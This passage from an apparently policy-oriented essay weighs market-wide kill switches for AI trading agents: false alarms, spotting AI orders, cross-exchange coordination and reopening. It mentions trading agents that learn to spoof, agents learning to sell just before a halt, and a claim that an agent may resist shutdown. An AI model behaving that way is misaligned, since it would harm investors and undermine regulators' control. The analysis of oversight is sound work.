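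Watching for too many AI orders on one side of the market fits the problem most closely, but it could produce many false alarms. US share trading runs for 390 minutes a day, or about 490,000 minutes in five years. If one AI crash happened in that time and a detector gave a false alarm in one minute out of every 10,000, it would cause about 49 needless halts for that one crash. A less sensitive detector would give fewer false alarms but react later to a real crash.

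*The Agentic Regulator* (2025) proposes using AI for oversight as well. Its design has four layers: a control module beside each model, firm-wide controls, agents run by the regulator, and independent auditors. The regulator's agents would look for signs of collusion or instability across firms, which addresses the main weakness of supervision inside a single firm. Using a case study of trading agents that learn to spoof, the paper argues that the layers could isolate such agents in real time.

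Using AI to monitor the whole market is a sensible way to spot patterns that no single firm can see. Letting it halt trading automatically is riskier, because the safeguard would then depend on AI that might share the trading agents' errors. It would be safer for AI to warn the regulator's staff while simple, published rules decide when trading stops. Staff would need time to act on a warning, so the rules would have to be good enough to work alone in the first few minutes.

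Published rules are vulnerable to the magnet effect, and agents that learn from experience could get very good at selling before a halt. An agent might learn that prices usually drop just before the switch takes effect and sell sooner each time, even if no one has told it that the switch exists.

### Finding the AI orders

A switch that stops only AI trading needs a way to distinguish AI orders from others. European rules partly meet this need by requiring firms to tell trading venues which orders came from an algorithm. The venues' records also include a code for the algorithm that made the investment decision and another for the one that executed it. Regulators mainly use these records afterwards, for example to investigate suspected manipulation.

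The codes identify an algorithm but not its type, so a simple program that splits up orders and a learning agent can both have one. To make the codes useful for an AI kill switch, firms would have to register which of their algorithms use a learned model, who supplied the model and what it decides. A venue could then block every algorithm that depends on a faulty model and leave the others running. The register would need constant updating, since firms may change models or suppliers without changing the identifying code.

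A market-wide kill switch would miss some AI-driven trades, such as those a trader enters by hand on an AI tool's advice. It could miss far more if thousands of customers ask similar chatbots what to do during a crash and then sell through their own accounts, because the exchange would see only ordinary customers selling. Members of the AI Consortium worried about this scenario and suggested that agents which actively drive customers' behaviour should have kill switches.

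Even if an exchange could identify every AI system correctly, removing them all could be a bad decision. Suppose investors want to sell $100m of shares, and the order book contains bids for $80m. AI systems account for 60% of the sales and 70% of the bids. If the exchange removes them, $40m of sales and $24m of bids remain. Bids cover 80% of the shares on sale before the switch and only 60% afterwards, so the price may fall faster without the AI. A selective switch would be safest in a market where AI systems do much more of the selling than the buying, but that balance can change within seconds.

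Stopping everyone from trading avoids this problem and removes the need to identify AI orders. But it is much more disruptive, because pension funds and companies with no connection to the fault have to wait too.

### Who could stop every market

Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on a blog by Bank of England staff, points out that an AI agent often has no single physical off-switch, because it may run on several cloud services in different countries. The post argues that an agent may even resist a shutdown. But an agent that trades still needs a broker and a market, so an exchange can reject its orders without finding the computer that runs it, just as a bank can freeze an account without finding its owner.

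A market-wide kill switch works only if enough exchanges and brokers act together. In 2016 CME paused its sterling futures while the pound kept falling elsewhere. A halt in one market could also lead an agent to sell something similar in another. If it can't sell S&P 500 futures in Chicago, it might sell European share futures in Frankfurt, and the halt would spread the problem to a market that had been calm.

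No single regulator has authority over all these markets. The US Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC suspend all trading in shares for up to 90 days, provided the President does not disapprove, but this power doesn't cover Treasuries, and the CFTC has its own responsibilities for futures. European shares, currencies and crypto each come under different authorities or, in some places, have little oversight. Hall told MPs in 2025 that if the Bank of England saw a worrying development in AI, it would usually speak first to the firms involved and then to other regulators. Those conversations would take far too long in a crisis that lasts minutes, although they are a good way to deal with a risk that grows over months.

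The authorities could agree on the rules beforehand, as US exchanges did for the market-wide halts. Even with agreed rules and nothing to decide, CME's staff needed about a minute to stop their markets by hand in March 2020. Regulators in three countries would take much longer if they had to discuss whether AI had caused a crash. An automatic signal that every venue has promised to obey would be faster, but each country would have to accept that a fault elsewhere could close its markets.

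A version limited to one country seems more realistic. The exchanges for a country's shares, options and share futures already halt trading together, so they could test an additional AI trigger without a new international agreement. They could also begin with a milder response than a full stop, such as cutting the size or number of orders that each agent can send. Breeden's wording allowed for guardrails that "limit" trading.

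### Open positions and reopening

A market-wide kill switch, like a single firm's, would leave some hedges unfinished, and firms could not complete them elsewhere until the markets reopened. The switch therefore needs an exception for trades that reduce risk.

A market-wide kill switch could include an exception that lets agents close positions but not open new ones. This works well for a single faulty agent. But if 50 agents all own the same shares, they close their positions by selling, so the exception allows the rush that the switch was supposed to stop. The exchange could instead collect these orders and match them in an auction, which would at least let buyers see how much was for sale. Brokers would also have to decide whether to demand more collateral during the halt, when their customers can't sell anything to raise the money.

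Reopening is easiest if a fault caused the halt and someone has fixed it. The AI Consortium minutes describe four steps for handling AI failures: identify the type of failure, detect how it shows up in practice, gather the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and apply controls chosen in advance. Within a 15-minute halt, a firm could probably replace the faulty model with a simpler program, but it could hardly retrain and test the model.

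Herding is harder to deal with because there may be no fault to fix. A halt would give people time to look for buyers, but the agents would then return with the same models, read the same news and could all decide to sell again. One option is to bring them back gradually. If the 50 agents in the earlier example all returned as sellers with a tenth of their normal limits, they would sell $500m between them instead of $5bn. The exchange could raise the limits once enough buyers had appeared, but firms would have to wait longer to reduce their risk.
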